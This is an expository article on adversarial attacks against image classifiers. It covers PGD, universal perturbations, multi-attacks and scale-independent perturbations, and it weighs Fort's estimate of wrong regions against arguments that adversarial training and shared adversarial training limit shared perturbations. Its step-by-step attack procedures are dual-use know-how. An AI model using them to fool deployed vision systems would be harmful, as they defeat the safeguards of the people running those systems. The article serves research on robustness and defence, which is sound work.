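# Whether adversarial training and input preprocessing can stop perturbations that fool many images or work at many strengths

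## Perturbations for one image, for many images and for many strengths

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "container ship". In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues worked out how to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier return the wrong label, according to the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and people looking at the altered picture usually don't notice it.

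Much of the research on defences since then has studied adversarial training, which trains the classifier on perturbed images, and input preprocessing, which alters every image before classification, for instance by compressing or resizing it. Researchers have mostly tested both against an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image. But a single perturbation can also mislead a classifier on many images, and some perturbations keep producing the same wrong label as the attacker makes them stronger.

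### Classifiers, norms and budgets

A classifier takes an image x as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, are 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit as the label.

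The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss for a label is minus the logarithm of that label's probability, so it is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers this loss for the correct labels, and an attacker tries to raise it. If f(x) is the vector of logits for an image x and y is the correct label, a perturbation δ succeeds when the largest entry of f(x + δ) belongs to a class other than y.

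Without a limit on δ, this would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a different picture. The size of δ is commonly measured by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the L2 norm, which is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains L∞ as a limit on how much each pixel can change, with no limit on how many pixels change, and cautions that no such norm perfectly matches what people find similar. The largest size the attacker is allowed is called the budget, ε.

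The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The budget is written as a fraction because most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Papers that keep the original range write the same budget as 8.

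The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker could use all of it to move one value by half the range, or spread it over all 3,072 values and move each by a little over 2 steps. Moving every value by the full 8 steps would require an L2 norm of about 1.74.

### How an attacker searches

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard search method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that most people use for L∞ budgets:

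1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Move every value by a fixed step in that direction.
3. Project. If any value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid pixel range. Return to step 2.

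With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that starts at the original and always moves the same way reaches the limit after four rounds and stays there. (The procedure climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

Step 2 requires the network's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these and knows everything else about the system. NIST also includes adaptive attacks in this category, which are designed to defeat a specific known defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the network's outputs, so must estimate gradients from queries, search without gradients, or compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A real attacker probably has less than white-box access, but researchers assume it because a defence that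 withstands the worst case should withstand weaker attacks.

PGD can fail because of mundane problems, such as a badly chosen step size, and a failed attack makes a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients, so it is a useful check on the other three. They ran the suite on more than 50 published classifiers, and nearly all were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that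 it was the strongest attack possible.

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to score classifiers. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation for a network of realistic size, so AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. The score is the share of test images still labeled correctly after all four. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the published score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

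The leaderboard fixes one perturbation budget for each track: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under L∞, 4/255 for ImageNet, and 0.5 for the L2 tracks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models across four of these tracks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under L∞ correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered test images and 75.28% under attack. AutoAttack remains the standard tool in this area, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

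### The two kinds of defence

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum. With θ for the network's parameters and L for the loss, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which is the worst perturbation for this image and this network. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. In practice, the trainer runs a few rounds of PGD on each image in a batch, then updates the parameters so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. PGD starts afresh on the next batch, against the updated network.

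If the inner problem were solved exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could succeed. PGD only approximates that solution, and the loss on hard datasets stays well above zero. The first CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. The maximum in the formula is inside the average, so each training image gets its own perturbation.

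Preprocessing leaves the formula for training alone and puts another function in front of the classifier. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, write the defended system as h(g(x)), where h is the classifier and g the transformation. They tried five choices of g:

- cropping the image and rescaling the crops
- storing each value in 3 bits, which leaves 8 levels where there were 256, so that a shift of a few steps often vanishes
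- JPEG compression
- discarding random pixels and rebuilding the simplest picture consistent with the rest
- reassembling the image from small patches of clean photographs

More recent versions of g regenerate the picture with a generative model.

Several of these functions are random or have no useful gradient, which interferes with step 2 of PGD. An attack may then fail because of gradient masking, even though perturbations that fool the classifier still exist. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that involve randomness, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop on each input. This rule keeps the leaderboard reliable but excludes much preprocessing, so the most widely quoted robustness scores are overwhelmingly for adversarial training.

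### One perturbation for one image or for many

In a per-image attack, the attacker has the picture in hand before computing anything. For each image xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, the task is to

find δᵢ that maximises L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

and the attacker solves it again from scratch for the next picture. Any wrong label will do, unless the attacker has a particular one in mind.

An attacker who wants a universal perturbation has a sample of images but not the ones that the perturbation will eventually meet. The task is to

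find one δ that maximises the average of L(f(x + δ), y) over images x of the relevant kind, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attacker computes the perturbation once, in advance, and then adds it to each image. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a single badly misclassified image could dominate the average loss across images while the predicted labels of the rest stayed the same. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore caps the loss from each image.

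Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) discovered that a single perturbation can fool many images, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, and the finding is usually dated to 2017, when the paper was formally published. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. If the current perturbation already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest additional change that moves the image across the boundary into another class, adds this change to the perturbation, and projects the sum back within the size limit. It makes repeated passes through the sample until the perturbation changes the labels of enough images.

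The researchers computed a perturbation for each of six networks, using 10,000 training images and an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Depending on the network, the perturbation changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, none of which were used to compute it. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of the labels. The perturbation computed on VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. Later work extended universal perturbations to object detection and image segmentation, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

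These numbers are not directly comparable with RobustBench scores. The six networks had no defence. A budget of 10/255, the popular choice for universal perturbations according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), is two and a half times what RobustBench allows on ImageNet. Work on universal perturbations also uses a different measure, the fooling ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes, including images the network already misclassified.

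Stanislav Fort added a third kind of attack. In a multi-attack, as Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, defines it, the attacker has a fixed list of n images X₁ to Xₙ and picks a target label cᵢ* for each. The task is to

find one P that minimises (1/n) × the sum over i of CE(f(Xᵢ + P), cᵢ*)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. A success might turn a cat into a tree, a tortoise into a plane and a house into a dinosaur with the same P, and Fort managed this for lists of over a hundred images. The objective contains no budget: Fort let P grow during the search and recorded its size.

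Universal perturbations and multi-attacks are both shared perturbations, meaning that the attacker adds one pattern unchanged to many pictures, but they are hard in different ways. A universal perturbation has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, though any wrong label counts. A multi-attack has to produce a specific label for every picture on the attacker's list, but its effect on other pictures doesn't matter.

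### Two meanings of "scale"

"Scale" can refer to the strength of a perturbation or to the resolution of an image, and Fort's experiments vary both.

Strength is the number α in X + αP, so the norm of the perturbation is α times the norm of P. A scale-independent attack is a P for which X + αP gets the same wrong label over a wide range of α. To find one, Fort reused the multi-attack loss with X + P, X + 2P, X + 3P and so on in place of different images, all with one target label. In one example the list ran to X + 60P. For all sixty to fit within a budget of 8/255, P could change each pixel value by at most about an eighth of one step (1/255). An attack over that range will therefore normally exceed any standard budget.

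Resolution is the number of pixels. Fort resized CIFAR-10 photographs to r × r pixels, added a perturbation of the same size, and then rescaled the result to the network's input size of 224 × 224. A larger r gives the attacker more numbers to set (150,528 at r = 224, compared with 3,072 at r = 32), but does not by itself determine how much each number changes. Resizing is also used as a defence, in which case the defender resizes the image after the perturbation has been added.

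A leaderboard score such as 75.28% measures how well a classifier performs when four attacks each search for a new perturbation for every test image and can change no value by more than 8/255. Some researchers measure robustness across a range of perturbation sizes. AttackBench, the benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), computes a robustness curve for each pairing of model and attack, though its purpose is to rank the attacks. Most people still cite the leaderboard score when they call a classifier robust. How much does that score imply about a single perturbation added to thousands of unseen images, one fitted to a list of images with a chosen label for each, or one that still works at many times that limit?

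## The case that wrong regions are too many to defend one by one

Fort used multi-attacks to estimate that every picture is surrounded by something like 10^100 separate regions of pixel space in which a classifier confidently returns some class, almost always a wrong one. A defender who corrects them one at a time will never finish. If that is right, a good score against per-image attacks implies little about shared perturbations, because an enormous number of wrong regions would remain even after a defense removed most of them.

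### How Fort fits one perturbation to many pictures

A multi-attack lowers the average of n cross-entropy losses, one for each picture and its chosen label. The gradient of this average with respect to P is the average of the n separate gradients, and the attacker moves P against it. To do so, Fort used Adam, an optimiser that people commonly use to train networks. For every pixel value, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

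m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

P ← P − η × m / (√v + a tiny constant)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999, and Adam also corrects m and v for starting at zero. Dividing by √v makes pixel values with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. Fort set the learning rate η to 0.01.

The main model attacked was a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The experiments used resized CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each one a fixed target class, chosen at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. All the experiments together took a few hours on a single GPU.

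### What the attacks achieved

At 224 × 224 pixels and with 200 steps of optimisation, Fort could give every picture its target label in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches more pictures changed in total, but not all of them did. Fort suspected that the optimiser was changing the easier ones. The averaged loss is also a little wasteful, since a picture that already has its target label still influences P. This was a plain method, and a better one could probably handle larger batches. In a run with 1,024 photographs, the number of successes grew with resolution.

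Images of Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the photographs were just as easy to attack, in equally large numbers. Fort also tried 64 copies of one photograph, each with different random noise added. When the noise was weak, no single P could make the network give the copies 64 different labels. The copies became as easy to separate as 64 different photographs only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3, and by then the network no longer recognised the original picture.

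Two other experiments changed the network. Fort trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and attacked groups of them through their averaged logits, using 128 pictures and 500 steps. The larger the group, the fewer pictures the attack could get reclassified. Fort also trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with the labels randomly shuffled, so the network had to memorise them. At any given perturbation strength, this network was easier to attack than one trained on the true labels.

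Fort chose a label for each of 288 points on a grid of sums X + αPₓ + βPᵧ, where X is a photograph of a plane, and optimised the perturbations Pₓ and Pᵧ together to produce those labels. On a map of the grid, the points labelled laptop spell "AGI" and those labelled turtle outline a tortoise, on a background of points labelled daisy. In the same way, an attacker can optimise a single perturbation so that a picture passes through five chosen classes as the perturbation gets stronger, or stays in one wrong class over a wide range of strengths.

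### From 160 pictures to 10^480 regions

Fort used a toy model to turn these successes into a number of regions. Suppose that N cells surround each picture within some distance, and that the network is confident of some class in each cell. The arrangement of cells differs from picture to picture. Take a perturbation that carries all n pictures into cells of some kind. For each picture, the chance that the cell has the right target label is 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so the chance for all n at once is (1/C)^n. With N such perturbations to try, the attacker can expect at least one success if

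N × (1/C)^n ≥ 1

The largest number of pictures that one perturbation can control is therefore about log N / log C. Turned round, this gives N ≈ C^n. With 1,000 classes and 160 pictures,

N ≈ 1000^160 = 10^480

Fort quoted the result more loosely, as 10 to a power of the order of 100.

The number of pictures that the attacker can control grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of wrong regions. If a defence removes all but one in a million of these regions, N falls from 10^480 to 10^474, and the number of pictures falls from 160 to 158. On this account, a defence can help a great deal near each picture but barely hinder an attacker who uses a shared perturbation.

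Fort concluded that strategies which rely on exhaustion face a major problem, because adding every wrongly classified neighbour to the training set with its correct label is practically impossible. Unless a defender can cover these neighbours "exponentially effectively", defence may be very hard. Fort attributed the difficulty to the number of input dimensions and the apparent smallness of each cell. Fort also called for more rigorous theory and later helped to design a defence, so the conclusion was more a warning than a claim that defence is impossible.

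### Large perturbations and undefended networks

Fort's evidence is about P without a budget. The perturbations' L∞ norms were smaller at higher resolutions but, as Fort acknowledged, still large compared with 8/255. An adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't cover perturbations of that size, so the attacks' successes don't contradict it.

Fort didn't attack an adversarially trained network or put any preprocessing in front of the classifier. The closest thing to a defence in the experiments was averaging several networks, which helped. A few months later, Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, defined attack resistance as the number of bits of input that an attacker must control to fix one bit of output. Fort assumed that it was constant across models, but added that adversarial training probably changes it. That is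 a sensible guess, but there is still no direct evidence that the results from undefended networks apply to defended ones.

### Whether adversarial training is an exhaustive defence

Adversarial training doesn't go through wrong regions one by one. If a CIFAR-10 picture's values all lie between 8 and 247, a budget of 8/255 allows each of its 3,072 values 17 whole-number settings, which makes 17^3072, or about 10^3780, possible pictures. A training run that passes 200 times through the 50,000 training pictures, with ten steps of PGD each time, produces 100 million perturbed pictures, a tiny fraction of the possibilities for even one picture. Yet the leading network on RobustBench labels about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under attack, though it trained on none of them. An ordinary network under attack gets almost none right.

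A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let it return "cat" when the score w · x + b is positive. If an attacker may change every value by up to ε, the lowest score that any permitted perturbation can produce is

w · x + b − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

If this number is positive, the classifier labels all 10^3780 pictures within the budget as cats. Training can increase the number directly by changing w, without examining any of those pictures. Deep networks have no such formula, so PGD has to search for the worst case, and it sometimes fails to find it. But each update to the parameters still changes the network's outputs across a whole neighbourhood of pictures, and on other pictures too.

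Fort's warning applies to a defender who adds a fixed set of adversarial pictures to the training data and stops there. The success of adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues depends on how well each correction carries over to points not used in training, rather than on the number of wrong regions in itself.

### How two regions around each picture can be enough

A simplified linear example shows a further problem with the estimate of N. Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and that near each of n cat pictures the boundary between the classes is flat and lies at an L2 distance of r. Each picture then has exactly two regions around it. Let uᵢ be the vector of length 1 that points from picture i straight toward its boundary. A perturbation P makes the classifier label picture i a dog when uᵢ · P is greater than r.

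Suppose also that the n directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. There is room for this as long as n is no larger than the number of pixel values. The attacker can then take

P = r × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

and lengthen it very slightly. The directions don't interfere with one another, so uᵢ · P equals r for every picture, and all n of them reach their boundaries together. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of P is r√n. Nothing shorter will do, because P needs a component of at least r along each of n perpendicular directions.

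For 160 pictures, √n is about 12.6, so one perturbation 12.6 times as long as a single-image attack changes the labels of all of them. The attacker can also leave any picture labelled a cat by dropping its uᵢ from the sum, so all 2^160 lists of labels are achievable. With C = 2 and n = 160, Fort's formula gives about 10^48 regions around each picture, but in this example there are only two.

The error comes from treating N regions around each picture as N perturbations to try. The boundaries around different pictures lie in different places. If the attacker marks, for every possible P, which region each picture would land in, the n sets of boundaries overlap and cut the space of perturbations into as many as N^n pieces, each with its own list of labels. For all C^n lists to be available, the attacker needs

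N^n ≥ C^n

which is true as soon as N ≥ C. Success with random targets among 1,000 classes therefore requires about 1,000 regions around each picture, one for each class. The figure of 10^480 looks like a count of joint lists of labels for 160 pictures. There may still be far more than 1,000 regions around a picture, but multi-attacks don't show it.

In the paper on language models, Fort moved towards this kind of accounting. There, an attacker alters the internal activations for a tokens of text (the word fragments that a language model processes) in order to dictate the next t tokens. If the same alteration has to work in n different texts at once, the longest continuation that the attacker can dictate is

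t_max = κ × f × a / n

where f is the fraction of each activation vector that the attacker controls and κ is a constant for the model. Fort described the n texts as multiplying the dimension of the output by n while the dimension of the perturbation stays the same. Each extra text uses up part of a fixed amount of control, and the number of regions around any one input doesn't enter the formula.

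### What is known about the regions themselves

Other experiments, including one of Fort's own, bear more directly on whether the wrong regions are small and separate. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through pixel space, each passing through a training picture, and searched each slice for a point that the network confidently assigned to a given class. The more extensive a region is, the fewer dimensions a random slice needs to hit it. For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class. The researchers therefore assigned each class region an effective dimension of more than 3,000, out of a possible 3,072.

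That is hard to reconcile with tiny cells. The effective dimension of a set is the square of a quantity called its Gaussian width, and for M isolated specks it can't exceed 2 × ln M. For 10^100 specks, that is at most about 460. To reach 3,000, a class would need more than 10^650 specks. Either the regions are broad or there are even more of them than Fort estimated, and broad regions seem a much simpler explanation. In the two-region illustration, almost any straight line through a picture eventually meets the other class, so the effective dimension is close to the maximum there too. However, the slices had no distance limit, so they don't show how much of a region lies close to the picture.

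In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues searched around individual pictures of handwritten digits for perturbations at right angles to one another, each with an L2 norm of at most 5. They found an average of 44 per picture for a fully connected network, and random mixtures of these fooled it 99% of the time. For a convolutional network they found about 15 per picture, and mixtures fooled it 80% of the time. If the wrong regions were scattered pockets, a mixture of perturbations from different pockets would usually land between them and not fool the network.

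The wrong regions do not seem to be cut off from one another. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tried to join pairs of pictures with the same predicted label by a path along which the label never changes. They found a path for every pair they tried: 1,000 in which both pictures were real, 1,000 in which one was adversarial, and 1,000 in which one was perturbed noise. The adversarial pairs matter most here because an isolated pocket of "puma" next to a photograph of something else would have no path to the real pumas.

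Fort's cells are regions of high confidence, which is a stricter condition than an unchanged label. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths on which the cross-entropy stays below 0.001, which means a probability above 99.9%. They could join a real picture of a golf ball to a picture of a revolver that the network classified as a golf ball, but the path needed several detours. On straight lines between two real pictures of the same class, the loss peaked at 2.27 on average, compared with 5.82 when one of the two was adversarial. So the adversarial pictures belong to the same region as the real ones, but are harder to connect to them.

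*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) examined six architectures, including ResNet-50, which Fort attacked. Swaminathan and Akgün drew closed loops, each through four pictures with the same label, and tried to fill each loop with a surface that stays inside the class. This is impossible if the loop runs around a hole. All 6,000 attempts succeeded. In a test region with a known hole, the method missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less, averaged over the pixels, so it could have missed very fine structure. Swaminathan and Akgün concluded that small changes to a picture can fool a network even if its regions are not fragmented.

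Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein proved in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) that certain networks have only connected decision regions if no hidden layer is wider than the input. The theorem doesn't cover a ResNet50, because its first layer turns 150,528 input values into 802,816.

A connected region can still approach one picture from many sides, like the fingers of a hand closing around a ball. A long path joining two points in the region doesn't rule this out. Fort's drawing on the plane photograph is good evidence that something of the kind happens. In a linear classifier, the part of any two-dimensional slice that belongs to one class is a single convex patch, which can't have the shape of a G. The three letters are separate patches of laptop in that slice, although they may join up outside it. So the regions around a picture are more intricate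 than two halves with a flat boundary. But 288 grid points can reveal at most 288 patches, so the figure of 10^100 still depends on the toy model.

### How the number of pictures should depend on distance

The linear illustration leads to a prediction that researchers can check. If n pictures require a perturbation of length r√n, then an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change at most

n = (ε / r)²

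pictures at once. At a fixed budget, the number of attackable pictures falls as 1/r². Suppose that a budget of 0.5 faces a network whose boundaries lie 0.05 from each picture. The attacker can change 100 pictures. If a defence moves the boundaries out to 0.1, the number drops to 25, and at 0.25 it drops to 4.

On Fort's region-counting model, removing 999,999 of every million wrong regions reduces the number of pictures an attacker can fool at once only from 160 to 158. On the linear model, doubling the distance to the boundary reduces it from 160 to 40. Fort recorded both the number of successes and the norm of P during each attack, which is nearly the right measurement, but only for undefended networks.

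Tramèr and colleagues had already proved the same inequality with the roles of pictures and perturbations reversed. For one picture, the largest number of orthogonal perturbations of length ε that can each have a component of at least r towards the boundary is the whole-number part of (ε/r)², capped at the number of dimensions. So, in the linear approximation, if a network has many independent weaknesses around one picture, a single perturbation can also fool it on many pictures.

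A similar rule holds for L∞ budgets. An appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which Tramèr also co-wrote, extends the lemma to patterns whose values are all +1 or −1. One such pattern can agree equally with k orthogonal ones, but only 1/√k as strongly as it agrees with itself. The single pattern can represent the shared perturbation, and the other k the directions in which k pictures are weakest. If each gradient is equally strong at every pixel value, the attacker needs an L∞ budget at least √k times the budget for one picture. If 1/255 is enough to change each picture alone, 8/255 could change at most 64 together.

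The prediction also accounts for the direction of Fort's result on groups of networks. Suppose that m networks have equal margins and equally steep but orthogonal gradients. Averaging their logits keeps the margin the same and divides the length of the gradient by √m. The boundary moves out by a factor of √m and n falls by a factor of m, so a group of ten should allow a tenth as many pictures at the same norm. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives some support for assuming orthogonality, because it found that different networks' gradients for the same picture were almost orthogonal. However, it compared separately designed ImageNet networks, while Fort's ten were copies of one design. Fort also fixed the number of steps instead of the norm, so the published result can confirm that n falls but not how fast.

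The assumption that different pictures have orthogonal directions does not hold exactly in real networks. Fawzi and colleagues computed 200 directions from 100 training pictures and found that a small CIFAR-10 network was also especially sensitive to them on unseen pictures. Projecting an adversarial perturbation onto these shared directions preserved 64% of its length, compared with 25% for random noise.

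Overlap changes the cost of an attack in a way that depends on the labels. Let uᵢ now be the direction that makes picture i more dog-like, and let the cosine between any two of these directions be c. To turn n cats into dogs, the attacker needs a perturbation of length

r × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)c) )

This levels off at r/√c however many pictures there are. With c = 0.1 it never exceeds 3.2r. But if half the pictures are cats and half are dogs, and the attacker wants to swap them, the shared component is no use, and the length is

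r × √( n / (1 − c) )

For 160 pictures and the same c, that is 13.3r, slightly more than if there were no overlap. The first case resembles a universal perturbation, and the second resembles a multi-attack with arbitrary targets. The 1/r² prediction is most reliable for multi-attacks. With a universal perturbation, the number of pictures may hardly matter once ε exceeds r/√c.

All of this assumes that P is small enough for the boundaries near each picture to be roughly flat, and Fort's perturbations may have been too large. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Router*, proposed a different mechanism for large shared perturbations, based on experiments with models that answer questions about images. If φ(x) is the model's internal representation of a picture x, then

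φ(x + P) ≈ φ(P) + J × x

where J is the matrix of slopes of φ at P. The first term is the same for every picture and carries them all to a distant part of the representation. The second lets the differences between pictures steer them to different outputs. When Li and colleagues added a perturbation to a blank image in one model, the result landed in the middle of the other perturbed pictures, as the formula implies, although they warn that the approximation has a sizeable error.

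This would explain why noise worked as well as photographs for Fort, since both only need to supply differences for the network to amplify. It would also explain why 64 nearly identical copies were so hard to separate. In this regime the relevant boundaries lie around P, far from any clean picture, and the distance r that adversarial training is meant to increase might have little influence on n. A fair test of the 1/r² prediction therefore has to keep P small enough that the network is still close to linear around each picture.

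## The case that protecting each image also limits a shared perturbation

If no perturbation within the budget can make a classifier mislabel a particular picture, then one that the attacker also adds to a thousand other pictures can't either, because using it elsewhere doesn't change its effect on that picture. Robust accuracy therefore limits how many pictures a shared perturbation can fool, however many wrong regions surround each picture. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) turned this argument into an inequality and then into a training method in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*.

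### Three risks and an inequality

Let S be the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those with an L∞ norm of at most 8/255. A risk is an average loss over pictures x with correct labels y, and Mummadi and colleagues define three:

expected risk = average of L(f(x), y)

universal risk = max over δ in S of [ average of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

adversarial risk = average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

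The universal and adversarial risks differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. With the maximum outside, the attacker commits to one δ for all pictures. For every network, and every S that includes the option of changing nothing,

expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk

The left-hand inequality holds because the attacker can choose δ = 0, which gives the expected risk. For the right-hand inequality, let δ* be the perturbation that achieves the universal risk. On any picture, the loss under δ* is no greater than the loss under the worst perturbation for that picture, because the attacker could also have chosen δ* there. Averaging both losses over all pictures preserves the inequality and gives the universal risk for the first and the adversarial risk for the second.

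If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, adversarial risk is 1 minus robust accuracy, and universal risk is the error rate under the most damaging shared perturbation.

The adversarial risk can be much higher than the universal risk. For example, if one permitted perturbation fools pictures A and B, another fools C and D, and none fools more than two of the four, then every picture is vulnerable and the adversarial risk is 100%, but the universal risk is only 50%. The two risks are equal only when a single perturbation is at least as damaging as any other on every picture.

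### What a robust accuracy of 70% rules out

Suppose a classifier has a true robust accuracy of 70% on 10,000 test pictures. For 7,000 of them, no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. A shared perturbation within the same budget can therefore cause errors on at most the other 3,000, or 30%. The fooling ratio is also at most 30%, because the predicted labels of those 7,000 pictures don't change.

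The classifier gets some of the 3,000 pictures wrong even without a perturbation. If its accuracy on clean pictures is 90%, it gets 1,000 of them wrong, so the shared perturbation can turn at most 2,000 correct labels into wrong ones.

Now suppose the attacker has to mislead the classifier on ten particular pictures, drawn at random. The chance that all ten are individually vulnerable is

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006

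or about one in 170,000. For nearly every list of ten, at least one picture is out of reach, so no shared perturbation within the budget can work on the whole list.

The same obstacle applies to multi-attacks. The largest batch in which Fort could give every picture its target was roughly 160. For 160 random pictures, the chance that all are vulnerable is 0.3^160, or about 10^-84. If every target is a wrong label, the attacker's chance is even lower, because each picture has to reach a particular wrong label rather than any wrong one.

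A robust accuracy of 70% means that 70% of pictures have no wrong region within the perturbation budget, and one such picture is enough to make a multi-attack on the whole list fail. Fort's region-counting model gave a very different answer because it assumed that a defence reduces the number of wrong regions evenly around every picture.

The inequality limits an attacker less if they can choose the pictures, and not at all if they choose only from the 3,000 vulnerable ones. It also allows partial success. Because it caps the share of pictures that can change, it allows about 307 to change on a random list of 1,024, and ten times as many on a list ten times as long. The 1/r² prediction instead caps the number of pictures that can change.

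### Training on perturbations that several pictures share

Standard adversarial training, as Mummadi and colleagues write it, minimises a mixture:

σ × adversarial risk + (1 − σ) × expected risk

With σ = 1, the trainer minimises an upper bound on the universal risk, provided that PGD finds perturbations close to the worst ones. The network loses accuracy on clean pictures because it learns to resist perturbations that are tailored to one picture and would be useless on others. That loss may be larger than necessary for a trainer who cares only about universal perturbations.

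Minimising the universal risk directly would be too slow, because the trainer would need a new universal perturbation, computed from a large sample of pictures, after every update to the network. Shared adversarial training is a compromise between the two:

1. Take a batch of d pictures and divide it into heaps of s pictures each. Mummadi and colleagues call s the sharedness.
2. Give each heap one random starting perturbation.
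3. Compute the gradient of the loss for every picture, average the gradients within each heap, and move the heap's perturbation by a fixed step in the direction of the sign of that average.
4. Project the perturbation back within the budget, and return to step 3 for a few rounds.
5. Add each heap's perturbation to all s of its pictures, and update the network's parameters on the results.

A batch of 128 pictures has two perturbations when the sharedness is 64. When the sharedness is 1, it has 128, and the procedure is standard adversarial training. Both settings need the same gradients, so they take the same time.

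The pictures in a heap share one perturbation, so strengthening its effect on one picture can weaken its effect on another. An attacker who maximises the average cross-entropy loss can then prefer one extreme error to two ordinary ones. In a heap of two pictures, for example, lowering the probability of the correct label to 0.0001 on one and leaving it at 0.9 on the other gives an average loss of 4.66. Lowering both probabilities to 0.1 would normally make both labels wrong, but the average loss would be only 2.30.

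Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap each picture's loss at −log 0.2, or about 1.61, much as *Universal Adversarial Training* does. The attacker then gains nothing by pushing the correct label's probability below 0.2. With the cap, the single extreme error scores 0.86 and the two ordinary errors score 1.61.

Larger heaps give tighter bounds. Let ρ(s) be the risk when heaps of s pictures share perturbations. If each large heap is the union of two smaller ones, then

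adversarial risk = ρ(1) ≥ ρ(2) ≥ ρ(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ(d) ≥ universal risk

Splitting a set of 2s images into halves never lowers the loss, because each half can keep the perturbation used for the whole set or switch to one that raises its loss further. The same reasoning extends to universal perturbations, since the best perturbation for a particular batch raises the loss on that batch at least as much as the best universal perturbation does.

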